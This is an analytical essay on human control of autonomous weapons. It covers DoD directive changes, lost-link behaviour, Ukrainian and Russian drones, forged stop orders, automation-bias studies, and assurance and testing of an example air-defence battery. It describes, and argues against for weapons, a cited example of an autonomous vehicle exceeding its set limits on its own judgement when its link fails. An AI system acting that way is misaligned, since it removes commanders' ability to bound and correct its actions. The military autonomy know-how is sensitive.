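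The Department of Defense also changed a verb between the 2012 and 2023 texts. In 2012, a weapon that couldn't finish an engagement in time had to terminate it or "seek" more operator input before continuing. The 2023 text requires it to terminate or "obtain" that input. A drone with a dead radio can seek input without obtaining it, so under the newer wording it has to terminate. The drafters may not have meant much by the change, and the clause applies only to a weapon that can't finish within its limits. It doesn't require a weapon still within those limits to stop when it loses contact.

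In another respect, the requirement became softer. The 2012 text required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" this behaviour, whereas the 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. Both Scharre and Human Rights Watch (2023) regard the new phrase as weaker.

In its 2012 text, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such clause. Designers are still constrained, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and most offensive weapons with such a mode need senior approval. Senior officials could also approve exceptions under the old text. But the old clause required designers to build in a particular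 behaviour, whereas the 2023 text relies on the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what the weapon is intended to do.

The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected crewed bases from a fixed position or crewed vehicles from on board. As Scharre points out, this meant people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers networked weapons with nobody beside them. The network link matters more for these weapons because their operators may have no other way to stop them.

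### Should a weapon hold fire when it loses contact?

The argument that it should goes roughly as follows:

1. A weapon may attack only while a person with the right authority still permits the attack.
2. People may withdraw that permission at any time, often because of facts that the weapon can't sense, such as a ceasefire.
3. A weapon that has lost contact can't find out that they have withdrawn it.
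4. If it attacks, it may therefore be attacking without permission, and nobody can stop it.
5. An attack can't be undone, while a force can usually make a missed attack later.
6. So the weapon should hold fire.

The first premise is too strict as stated. Nobody thinks an artillery strike is unauthorised because the gunner can't call the shell back. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications don't work. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has chosen to fire, so in Horowitz's view people have already exercised the judgement that American policy requires. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he is well informed about what the policy means but not neutral about whether it is adequate.

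Permission must therefore be able to outlast contact for some time, and how long depends on how quickly the relevant facts can change. A ceasefire or a passing bus is unlikely during a 30-second missile flight but much more likely while a munition searches for 20 minutes. A supporter of the argument can revise the first premise to say that permission survives loss of contact only for a stated period, but then the weapon doesn't have to hold fire as soon as it loses contact.

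The premise about missed attacks holds for a strike on a parked tank, which will probably still be there tomorrow. It fails for the battery, because the deaths caused by a bomber it doesn't stop are also irreversible.

The strongest objection to making weapons hold fire whenever they lose contact is that an enemy with a good enough jammer can disarm them all at once, at a time it chooses, so the rule fails in the conditions many of these weapons were built for. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones, and that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. UNN likewise calls electronic warfare one of the main drivers of autonomy.

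When a weapon loses contact with its operator, its authority should stay the same or shrink, but never grow. This doesn't require it to hold fire in every case. Suppose an operator has selected a tank and the drone still has it in view when the jamming starts. The drone can continue for a short, preset time, because a person chose that target moments ago. If nobody has selected a target yet, a semi-autonomous drone should hold fire. A commander who wants it to search alone has to grant that broader permission before launch.

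Under this rule, the drone swarm whose target tanks have scattered should not search for them if nobody answers its request for new authority. It can circle and keep calling until its permission expires, fly home, or attack an alternative target that the brigade selected before launch. Jamming can still prevent the attack on the tanks, and no version of the rule avoids that unless the brigade lets the swarm choose its own targets.

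### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

Many Ukrainian drones already work in a similar way. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays an account by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which can keep following it even if the video or command link breaks. Soldiers call this "target lock". McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025 after its link had failed.

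A drone's own movement can break its link, even without jamming. Zhluktenko describes a strike drone called the Hornet, which communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. When it dives steeply, its antenna can lose its line of sight to the satellite. Under a strict rule to hold fire whenever the link is lost, the Hornet would sometimes abort an attack because its dive had cut the link.

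Zhluktenko adds that systems on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop. The drones in Operation Spiderweb may have operated with slightly less human control. Ukraine said that some of those that lost their signal continued along a planned route and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. This account doesn't make clear whether an operator had picked a particular aircraft before each signal dropped or the software found one at the end of the route.

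### How autonomous is the V2U?

The Russian V2U drone is the best-known candidate for a weapon that goes beyond target lock and chooses its own targets. The claim comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service, which called the ability to search for and select targets autonomously the drone's "key feature" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The service examined the drone's parts and found a small Chinese computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which is powerful enough to run image-recognition software on board.

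Those parts make it plausible that the drone can choose targets, but don't prove it. Calibre Defence infers the V2U's autonomy from its camera and computer, provided its AI models are effectively trained. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, early examples also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so somebody may have been able to communicate with them in flight.

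McAuliffe reports that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, and takes this as a sign that no operator controlled them. This is better evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the V2U selects targets, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. To show that it does, investigators would need its software or a set of strikes that preset coordinates can't explain.

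Some Ukrainian statements also suggest that the technology is less advanced. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, considered AI that picks a target and decides to attack to be still in early combat testing on both sides in mid-2026. He was speaking mainly of larger, Shahed-type drones. A November 2026 study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, states directly that Russia uses weapons that keep homing after they lose contact, but attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some of them choose their own targets.

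Investigators may have had better evidence from a Russian strike in 2026. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage, with readable, unencrypted object-recognition code. Such code can show what a drone was built to recognise, but not necessarily why it hit a particular target. McAuliffe describes what appears to be the same strike, on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, and says that people picked the general area while software picked the final strike point. McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy. If the software chose among several possible targets in that area, the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

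It is well established that the V2U carries the hardware to select targets, and fairly likely that later versions fly without an operator. It is plausible that they regularly choose their own targets in combat, but the public evidence comes mostly from one side in the war. If the later versions do lack a radio, no stop order can reach them after launch. Their permission to attack then lasts until the battery runs out, unless their designers built in a timer or a boundary that ends it sooner.

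### Forged stop orders

A weapon with a working radio can reasonably accept a stop order on weaker proof than a fire order. If an attack on the wrong object is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the weapon should fire only when a fire order is more than 90% likely to be genuine, but it should stop when a stop order is more than 10% likely to be genuine. In practice, a battery might require signatures from two officers to fire but let any one crew member stop it.

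An enemy may prefer forging stop orders to jamming, because a jammer reveals its location by transmitting continuously, while a forged order takes a fraction of a second to send and the crew may believe it. Forgeries also make genuine stop orders less credible. If the enemy sends ten false orders for every real one, each order has only a 9% chance of being genuine, which is below the threshold for stopping. The crew would then be right to ignore them all, even if the genuine order would have prevented an attack on an airliner.

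Relaxing the rules on who may stop a weapon is safer than relaxing the rules on how those people prove their identity. Checking a signature takes very little time, so the battery can require one even for a stop order. Stop orders also need the same protection against replay as attack orders.

Designers could let an unsigned order impose a brief hold that ends unless a signed order confirms it. That works for a loitering munition with 20 minutes to spare, but if an enemy sent the unsigned order to an air-defence battery, an approaching bomber could cover 15 km during a 60-second hold. A switch on the launcher is a better emergency stop for the battery because an enemy can't operate it by radio, though it requires a person close enough to reach it.

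## Human judgement at the moment of decision

Even if a commander sets every limit with care, the attack may still depend on an operator with a screen and a few seconds to decide. States, campaigners and researchers disagree about how much that operator must know and do. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", and researchers in Australia proposed "meaningful human command" in 2026.

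### Three standards

A US Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that an accountable person makes an informed decision before any use of force. The directive doesn't use the words "human in the loop", and he says the omission was deliberate. His example is the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode. In his view, both the commander who authorised its use and the operator who switched it to automatic exercised judgment, although nobody approved individual shots.

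Under this standard, the commander of the example battery would have to understand what the battery will attack during the half hour when it fires by itself, and answer for the result, but nobody would have to look at each track.

Meaningful human control requires more of the people near the weapon. Madison and colleagues describe two ideas behind it: a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, isn't in control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier surveys of definitions: trained and well-informed operators, the means and time to intervene, thorough testing, and a system for holding people to account. The battery's operator would then need to understand each track well enough to judge it, and have time to stop the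 launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical basis. They borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from the debate on free will, where it means roughly that people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding, and if that way of deciding responds to reasons. They set two conditions for a machine to be under meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. The "tracing" condition is that its actions can be traced back to somebody's proper moral understanding. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians that uses the same framework, explains that one such person among the designers or users is enough.

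*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that the tracking condition depends on whether a machine's behaviour would change if people's reasons did, whereas engineers usually think of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine. We can test the battery for this by taking a case where it is about to fire at a bomber over open fields and changing one fact. If the bomber were over the town, the area limit would stop the launch. But if the bomber's crew had just radioed that they were defecting, the software would still fire unless a person heard the message and stepped in. Only the operator can respond to reasons nobody coded, so the battery meets the tracking condition no better with an operator who approves everything than with no operator.

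Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong requirement for autonomous machines, because constant supervision slows them down and relies on a radio link that the enemy can jam. They would instead extend "mission command" to machines. Under this practice, common in Western armies, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. The battery's commander might tell it to keep bombers away from the bridge until 14:30 without dropping wreckage on the town.

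### Where the standards disagree

Three cases bring out the differences:

| Standard | The battery fires by itself, within its grant | An operator approves six tracks without understanding them | A cut-off battery detects a bomber just outside its permitted area, heading for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Acceptable if the commander understood the grant | Unclear, because the wording sets no minimum | Hold fire |
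| Meaningful human control | Acceptable only if a supervisor has time to understand and stop each shot | Not acceptable | Hold fire |
| Meaningful human command | Acceptable | Acceptable if the attacks fit the commander's intent | Possibly fire |

The control row uses the supervisory version of that standard. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, a battery that fires by itself could meet the standard without a supervisor if it responded to the right reasons and somebody understood it.

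The last cell follows from a fictional example by Hepworth and colleagues, in which a self-driving vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. Its commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway because the purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

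Letting the vehicle's authority grow when its link fails is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon's authority should never grow that way. If the battery worked the same way, it could fire at a bomber outside its area because the commander wanted the bridge kept safe. Hepworth and colleagues could reply that they also want machines to stay within certified limits, and that a weapon's permitted area would be one of these. They would then need to say which limits a machine may relax, and for attacks the answer would look much like an ordinary bounded grant. Their proposal also relies on the machine having some working understanding of the commander's intent, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding.

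### "A person approved it, therefore it was controlled"

A force that uses semi-autonomous weapons can defend any given attack by pointing out that a person approved it. Spelled out, the defence is:

1. The operator had adequate information about the target.
2. The operator had time to use it.
3. The operator was competent to judge it.
4. The operator could refuse.
5. If a person in that position approves an attack, the attack is under human control.
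6. So this attack was under human control.

Approval alone establishes none of the first four. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics consider an operator "in the kill chain" too loose a requirement for much the same reasons: the operator may have too little information or too little time to decide, and the way a screen presents information can bias the decision.

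If the battery's screen shows only "Track 14: bomber, 97%", the operator can't check the label, and their approval only repeats the software's judgement. An operator who also sees the camera image and the day's flight plans has some evidence that the classifier didn't use. Adding the radar picture helps less than it appears to, because the software's label came from the same radar, and whatever misled the software may also mislead the operator.

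### Twelve seconds per aircraft

Suppose that in good conditions the battery tracks and identifies an aircraft within 20 seconds of detecting it. The last useful launch comes 93 seconds after detection, so the operator has 73 seconds to judge a single aircraft. That is enough time to study the image, look through the flight plans and perhaps call headquarters.

If six aircraft arrive together and the operator takes them in turn, each gets

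$$\frac{93 - 20}{6} \approx 12 \text{ seconds}.$$

If one aircraft looks odd and the operator spends 30 seconds on it, the other five get less than 9 seconds each. Keeping the option of a second shot also cuts the time, to 8.5 seconds per aircraft, because the first launches then have to happen by 71 seconds.

A force can get more checking time by adding operators. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can check three aircraft before the last useful launch and two operators can check six. A single operator could instead approve all six as one formation and spend the whole 73 seconds on that decision, but if one of the six were an airliner flying close to five bombers, the operator would approve it as a target too.

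An operator can therefore have enough time to judge a lone aircraft but not a raid on the same afternoon, even with the same screen and button. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that human involvement guarantees little if the system works at a pace far beyond human abilities.

### Competence, and the experiments on bad advice

A competent operator knows when to doubt a machine's output. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. This bias can make people act on wrong advice, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is good.

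*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment set in a military context. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. An adviser, presented as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers.

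People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The data fit this explanation, but switching isn't the same as bias, because half of the advice was correct. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, with no time limit. Guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is more or less guessing does no worse by taking advice.

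*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

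Those percentages are shares of all trials, including the half in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated by the statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The trials behind these estimates seem to include some in which the wrong advice repeated the person's own mistake. If people's first answers were right as often as they were during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), then cadets who started with a correct answer switched to the AI's wrong one roughly 11% of the time, and civilians roughly 35%.

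The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so it doesn't come only from being better at recognising aircraft. Training may explain it, though the study can't show that. The cadets were students, not air-defence crews, and everyone in the experiment had to give an answer before seeing the advice. An operator usually sees the software's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

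Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate (44.4% and 45.1% of trials), which they interpret as algorithm aversion. On their reading, training reduced misplaced trust but not misplaced distrust. These rates are doubtful because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, and participants who kept that answer did not reject the advice.

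### Freedom to refuse

An operator with a working "refuse" button may still rarely press it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

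The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people, online). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A human-looking robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that answered by text.

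It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They found the task hard, rated the robot as better at it than themselves, and never learned which answers were correct. The robot disagreed with them in six of 12 trials, whereas a perfect robot would disagree with someone who is right 72% of the time in only three or four. A careful participant might have noticed this, but it would be hard to spot during a difficult memory test. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and that future studies should recruit people with relevant expertise. Their result is best read as evidence of what happens when people are unsure of what they saw and can't check the machine, as would be true of the battery's operator on a cloudy night.

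In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, by contrast, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and none described following it blindly. However, these findings come from participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people who distrust a computer's moral advice may still trust it to identify targets.

Organisations can also make refusal difficult. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell crews to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them and not with the operator's psychology. The design of the firing control also matters, because psychologists have found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An operator has to act to allow a bad shot if the battery needs approval to fire, but can allow one by doing nothing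 if the battery fires unless somebody objects. In the second case, the operator may find it easier to accept the shot than to prevent it.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 2% of the battery's recommendations to attack are wrong. If the operator catches 80% of the wrong ones, the share of recommendations that end in a wrong approval is

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.004 = 0.4\%.$$

If 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches 80% of the errors still allows 4 attacks on the wrong object per 1,000 recommendations, and one who catches 30% allows 14. Both catch rates are plausible. The cadets probably kept their correct answers in about nine cases out of ten, while Holbrook's participants kept their first identification in only 33% to 42% of cases when the robot disagreed.

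The machine's error rate and the operator's chance of catching an error aren't independent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose that engineers halve the battery's error rate from 2% to 1%, but after months of good recommendations the operator becomes less vigilant and catches 30% of errors instead of 80%. Wrong approvals would rise from 0.4% to 0.7% of all recommendations.

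Operators also reject correct recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 980 correct ones, 49 enemy aircraft get through. Assume, as in the discussion of forged stop orders, that a wrong attack does nine times as much harm as a missed one. If a missed attack counts as one unit of harm, the operator who prevents 16 wrong attacks avoids 144 units and causes 49, which is clearly worthwhile. The operator who prevents 6 avoids 54 units and causes the same 49, which barely justifies the delay.

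A force that relies on human approval therefore needs to know its operators' catch rate. It could measure this in exercises by inserting simulated tracks with wrong labels. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two ways to raise the catch rate: make operators deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or show it only when they ask. Both take time, and an operator with 12 seconds per aircraft has little to spare.

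### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this identification and, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's inquiry is better known for the narrower finding that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them.

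The equipment worked, and the trained people who made the decision were free to hold fire. The correct information was on board, but it didn't reach the captain in a form he believed. The information premise therefore has to be about what the operator understands, which a log of what the screens displayed can't establish.

The Vincennes crew distrusted correct information from their system, whereas the American Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 accepted their system's errors. If designers try to prevent one of these mistakes by telling crews to trust the machine more or less, they make the other more likely.

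The case shows that a person can meet most reasonable conditions for control and still attack the wrong aircraft. It does not establish that the ship should have fired automatically or that people should have stayed out of the decision, because an automatic mode would have spared the airliner only if its rules required evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Human control also makes somebody answerable for an attack and lets them act on reasons that no programmer foresaw.

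### Deciding earlier

Horowitz would drop the language of loops because he thinks it falsely implies that people continuously oversee each shot, which they don't do even with many conventional weapons. In his view, the human decisions that matter come earlier, when a commander authorises force and chooses a weapon that testers have shown to work against that kind of target. He thinks relying on these earlier decisions is easiest where the surroundings are simple. He considers an autonomous aircraft hunting bombers a harder case than a missile, but still workable. An autonomous tank, he argues, would need much more human oversight because it could meet many different situations and targets.

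The example battery gives this argument some support. An officer who had all morning to check the day's flight plans cleared 39 of the 41 silent aircraft that the battery's crew should have left alone. An operator with 12 seconds per aircraft is unlikely to do as well. People who decide early may also have time to consult a lawyer and write down their reasons. Anyone who cares about control should therefore want the most important judgements made early.

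However, the early decision can't account for what nobody knew in the morning, such as an airliner diverted by a storm. Early and late judgement catch different mistakes, and a final check is most useful when earlier work has left few cases to decide. If advance planning settles four of the six aircraft in the raid, the operator has about 36 seconds for each of the other two. Horowitz is right that a last-second click isn't necessary for human control, and the experiments show that it isn't sufficient either, but neither point justifies dropping the late check whenever it is inconvenient.

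Human Rights Watch objects to the American wording. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 US directive says what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The 2023 text also deleted several references to "control", a term Human Rights Watch prefers because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act of stopping a weapon. A commander who thinks carefully about an attack but has no means of stopping it exercises judgement without control. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department removed the references for technical accuracy, because people had asked how control differed from judgement.

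The first part of the objection is correct. Horowitz's "informed human decision" is a reasonable reading, but the requirement doesn't specify how informed the decision must be, or how long before the attack it can be made. A missile at sea and a tank in a town do need different levels of oversight, as defenders of the requirement usually argue, and "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". But the standard for each weapon can still be definite. The Department of Defense could require every approved weapon to come with a statement of what its operator must know, how many targets one person may handle at once, and how many seconds each decision needs. For the battery, an entry of "20 seconds per aircraft, three aircraft per operator" would show that a single operator facing six bombers falls short of the standard.

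## The assurance case

Anyone who lets the example battery fire by itself needs good reasons to think it will stay within its grant. Engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Companies in safety-critical industries write these cases for regulators. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

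A case starts with one claim about the whole system, which is divided into smaller and smaller claims until a test report or a calculation can support each one directly. The case also has to list its assumptions, such as "every airliner in the sector has filed a flight plan".

Most engineers who draw a case as a diagram use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, shows how smaller claims support a larger one, and a circle, called a solution, points to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context and assumptions. A small hollow diamond marks an unfinished part.

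GSN also has symbols for doubts, which engineers call defeaters. Suppose the claim is that a classifier doesn't mistake airliners for bombers, and the evidence is that it labelled 1,000 pictures of airliners correctly. Another picture of an airliner that it labelled as a bomber would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the claim is false. Finding out that all 1,000 pictures were taken at noon in July would be an undercutting defeater. The claim might still be true, but the test would no longer give much reason to believe it.

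### The battery's case

The top claim for the battery is that it does not engage without valid authority and adequate identification. The assurance case must define "adequate". If it means only that a track has met the grant's evidence rule (two unanswered queries, no matching flight plan and a camera image of a bomber), the claim can hold even when the missile hits an airliner. The case must also show that tracks meeting the rule are enemy bombers.

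"Does not" can't mean "never" either, because no system is free of risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, therefore judges a system by whether its remaining risks are acceptable. For the battery, an illustrative limit is one wrong attack, on average, in ten years of continuous operation. The framework's standard top claim also requires the system to achieve its purpose, so a full case would need a second top claim about stopping bombers.

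The first top claim divides into six:

| Claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: the battery acts only on a genuine, current grant and stays within its area, period and launch limit | Mathematical proof for the program that checks the limits; tests of its clock and position measurement | Jamming makes the measured position wrong |
| Sensing: each track follows one real object | Live flights, recorded radar data, simulated clutter | The radar loses one aircraft and gives its track number to another |
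| Identification: tracks that meet the evidence rule are almost always enemy bombers | Camera tests on new images; field data on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer | A storm diverts airliners away from their flight plans |
| Human decision: the operator can recognise and stop a wrong shot in the time available | Timing analysis; exercises with deliberately wrong labels | Six aircraft arrive together |
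| Release hardware: the launcher cannot fire without release consent | Circuit analysis; tests with heat, vibration, radio interference and broken parts | One damaged cable carries both the consent and the fire command |
| Security: an enemy cannot forge a grant, alter the software or feed it false data | Code analysis; attacks by hired testers | The enemy finds a new method after the tests |

The other five claims depend on the security claim, because a proof about the limit-checking program is worthless if an intruder can replace that program. Organisations often miss this dependence when separate teams test safety and security. Kapusta and colleagues describe penetration testers who look for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each team can honestly report that its own part is acceptable, although neither has tested whether altered images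 could fool the AI.

Representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies asked for much the same evidence when they discussed inspection robots at a 2024 workshop. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the representatives expected a case to cover fallback modes as well as normal ones, state its assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and show that operators could intervene. They also wanted tests to demonstrate that the AI and the safety system were independent. None of these bodies approves weapons, but their requests can easily be applied to them. In the battery, the second computer that controls release consent is a safety system of this kind.

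### Hazard analysis

Even if all six claims in the table are true, an interceptor launched with valid authority at a correctly identified bomber could still home on an airliner flying nearby. Engineers use hazard analysis to find such gaps. They list the conditions that could lead to death, injury or damage, trace how each could arise, and decide what to do about it. Here they might add a seventh claim about the missile's seeker, or forbid launches when another aircraft is within a few kilometres of the target.

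The US military's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident it could cause and how likely that accident is. Any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories. Even if engineers rate the accident "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, the risk is still medium. They can remove a hazard from the list only by eliminating it, and no amount of training or warnings counts as elimination.

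The standard also ranks the remedies. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to reduce it, then add protective devices, then add warnings, and rely on training and procedures last. For the battery, a release circuit that stays dead outside the permitted period is a better remedy than instructing the crew to switch the launcher off at 14:30.

Software needs different treatment because engineers seldom have a failure history from which to estimate its probability of failing. MIL-STD-882 therefore combines severity with the degree of control that the software has, and uses the result to set how rigorously engineers must examine it:

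| Degree of control | In the example battery | Work required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts, and nothing else can detect an error and step in | It fires by itself with no independent check | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| The software acts, but an independent mechanism has time to step in | A second computer controls release consent | The same |
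| Someone or something else must complete each command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | An operator approves each track using separate evidence | The same, without the code analysis |
| The software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | It suggests which sector to search first | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |

Software with no bearing on safety needs no safety work. (The standard calls the first two degrees of control "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but they don't match the weapon classes of the same names.)

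A contractor can reduce its work by arguing that an operator's approval puts the battery's software in the third row. That argument is fair only if the operator is an independent safeguard. An operator who has 12 seconds per aircraft and sees only the software's label is not an independent safeguard, so the software should get the fuller examination. The research on human judgement therefore helps determine how much of the code somebody has to check.

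The current edition of MIL-STD-882 appears to be edition E, issued in 2012 and first amended in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega, two Pentagon safety officials, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in edition E and that an edition F would follow if the responsible council approved a revision. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended edition E as the most current, and a supplement the US Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still cites edition E.

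### What testing can establish

The simplest evidence for the top claim would be to test the whole battery and count its mistakes. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

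After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the battery fails less than about once in 100 trials. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 clean trials. If they see a single failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total for the same claim.

A rate of one in 10,000 would still be far too high for this battery. In the earlier example, 90 friendly and civilian aircraft crossed its sector every day, so at that rate it would wrongly attack one every 111 days on average. Ten years of such traffic comes to 328,500 aircraft. Supporting a limit of one wrong attack in that time by testing alone would take nearly a million error-free trials.

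At 20 live test flights a day, even 30,000 trials would take more than four years. The army could instead run the battery on ordinary air traffic with its launcher disabled and record which aircraft it would have attacked. One battery would observe 30,000 aircraft in 333 days, and ten batteries would do it in about a month.

But the formula assumes independent trials under representative conditions. Airliners fly the same routes every day, so a classifier that recognises Monday's 9:10 flight will probably recognise Tuesday's too. If the 30,000 aircraft amount to only 300 different situations, the bound could be as weak as 1%. Peacetime traffic also includes no jamming and no enemy trying to look like an airliner or make an airliner look like a bomber.

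Simulation can supply the missing conditions cheaply, but its results are only as accurate as its models of the radar and camera. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that a model's fidelity and assumptions limit what a simulation can establish, while physical tests cover a limited range of situations for a limited time. The usual compromise is to compare some simulated runs with live flights and trust the simulator only where the two agree.

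An assurance case can use the structure of the system to reduce testing. In the example, radio queries and flight plans clear 88 of the 90 aircraft each day. The camera has to classify only the other two, one airliner and one friendly aircraft with broken equipment, which adds up to 7,300 aircraft over ten years. It can then misclassify one in 7,300, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 22,000 error-free trials instead of nearly a million.

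This saving depends on the queries and flight plans working as well as they did on the day of the example, even when the camera works poorly. A storm can weaken two safeguards at once by diverting airliners from their planned routes and blurring the camera's view. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns more generally that duplicate components may share software, calibration or a power supply. If the silent friendly aircraft is the same model as the enemy's bombers, no camera can settle which side it belongs to.

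Proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Engineers could prove, for example, that the second computer's program never sends consent after 14:30 by its own clock, but they would still have to test the clock. Unlike the camera's classifier, this program follows rules that people wrote. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), such programs pose no new testing problem, even if somebody calls them AI.

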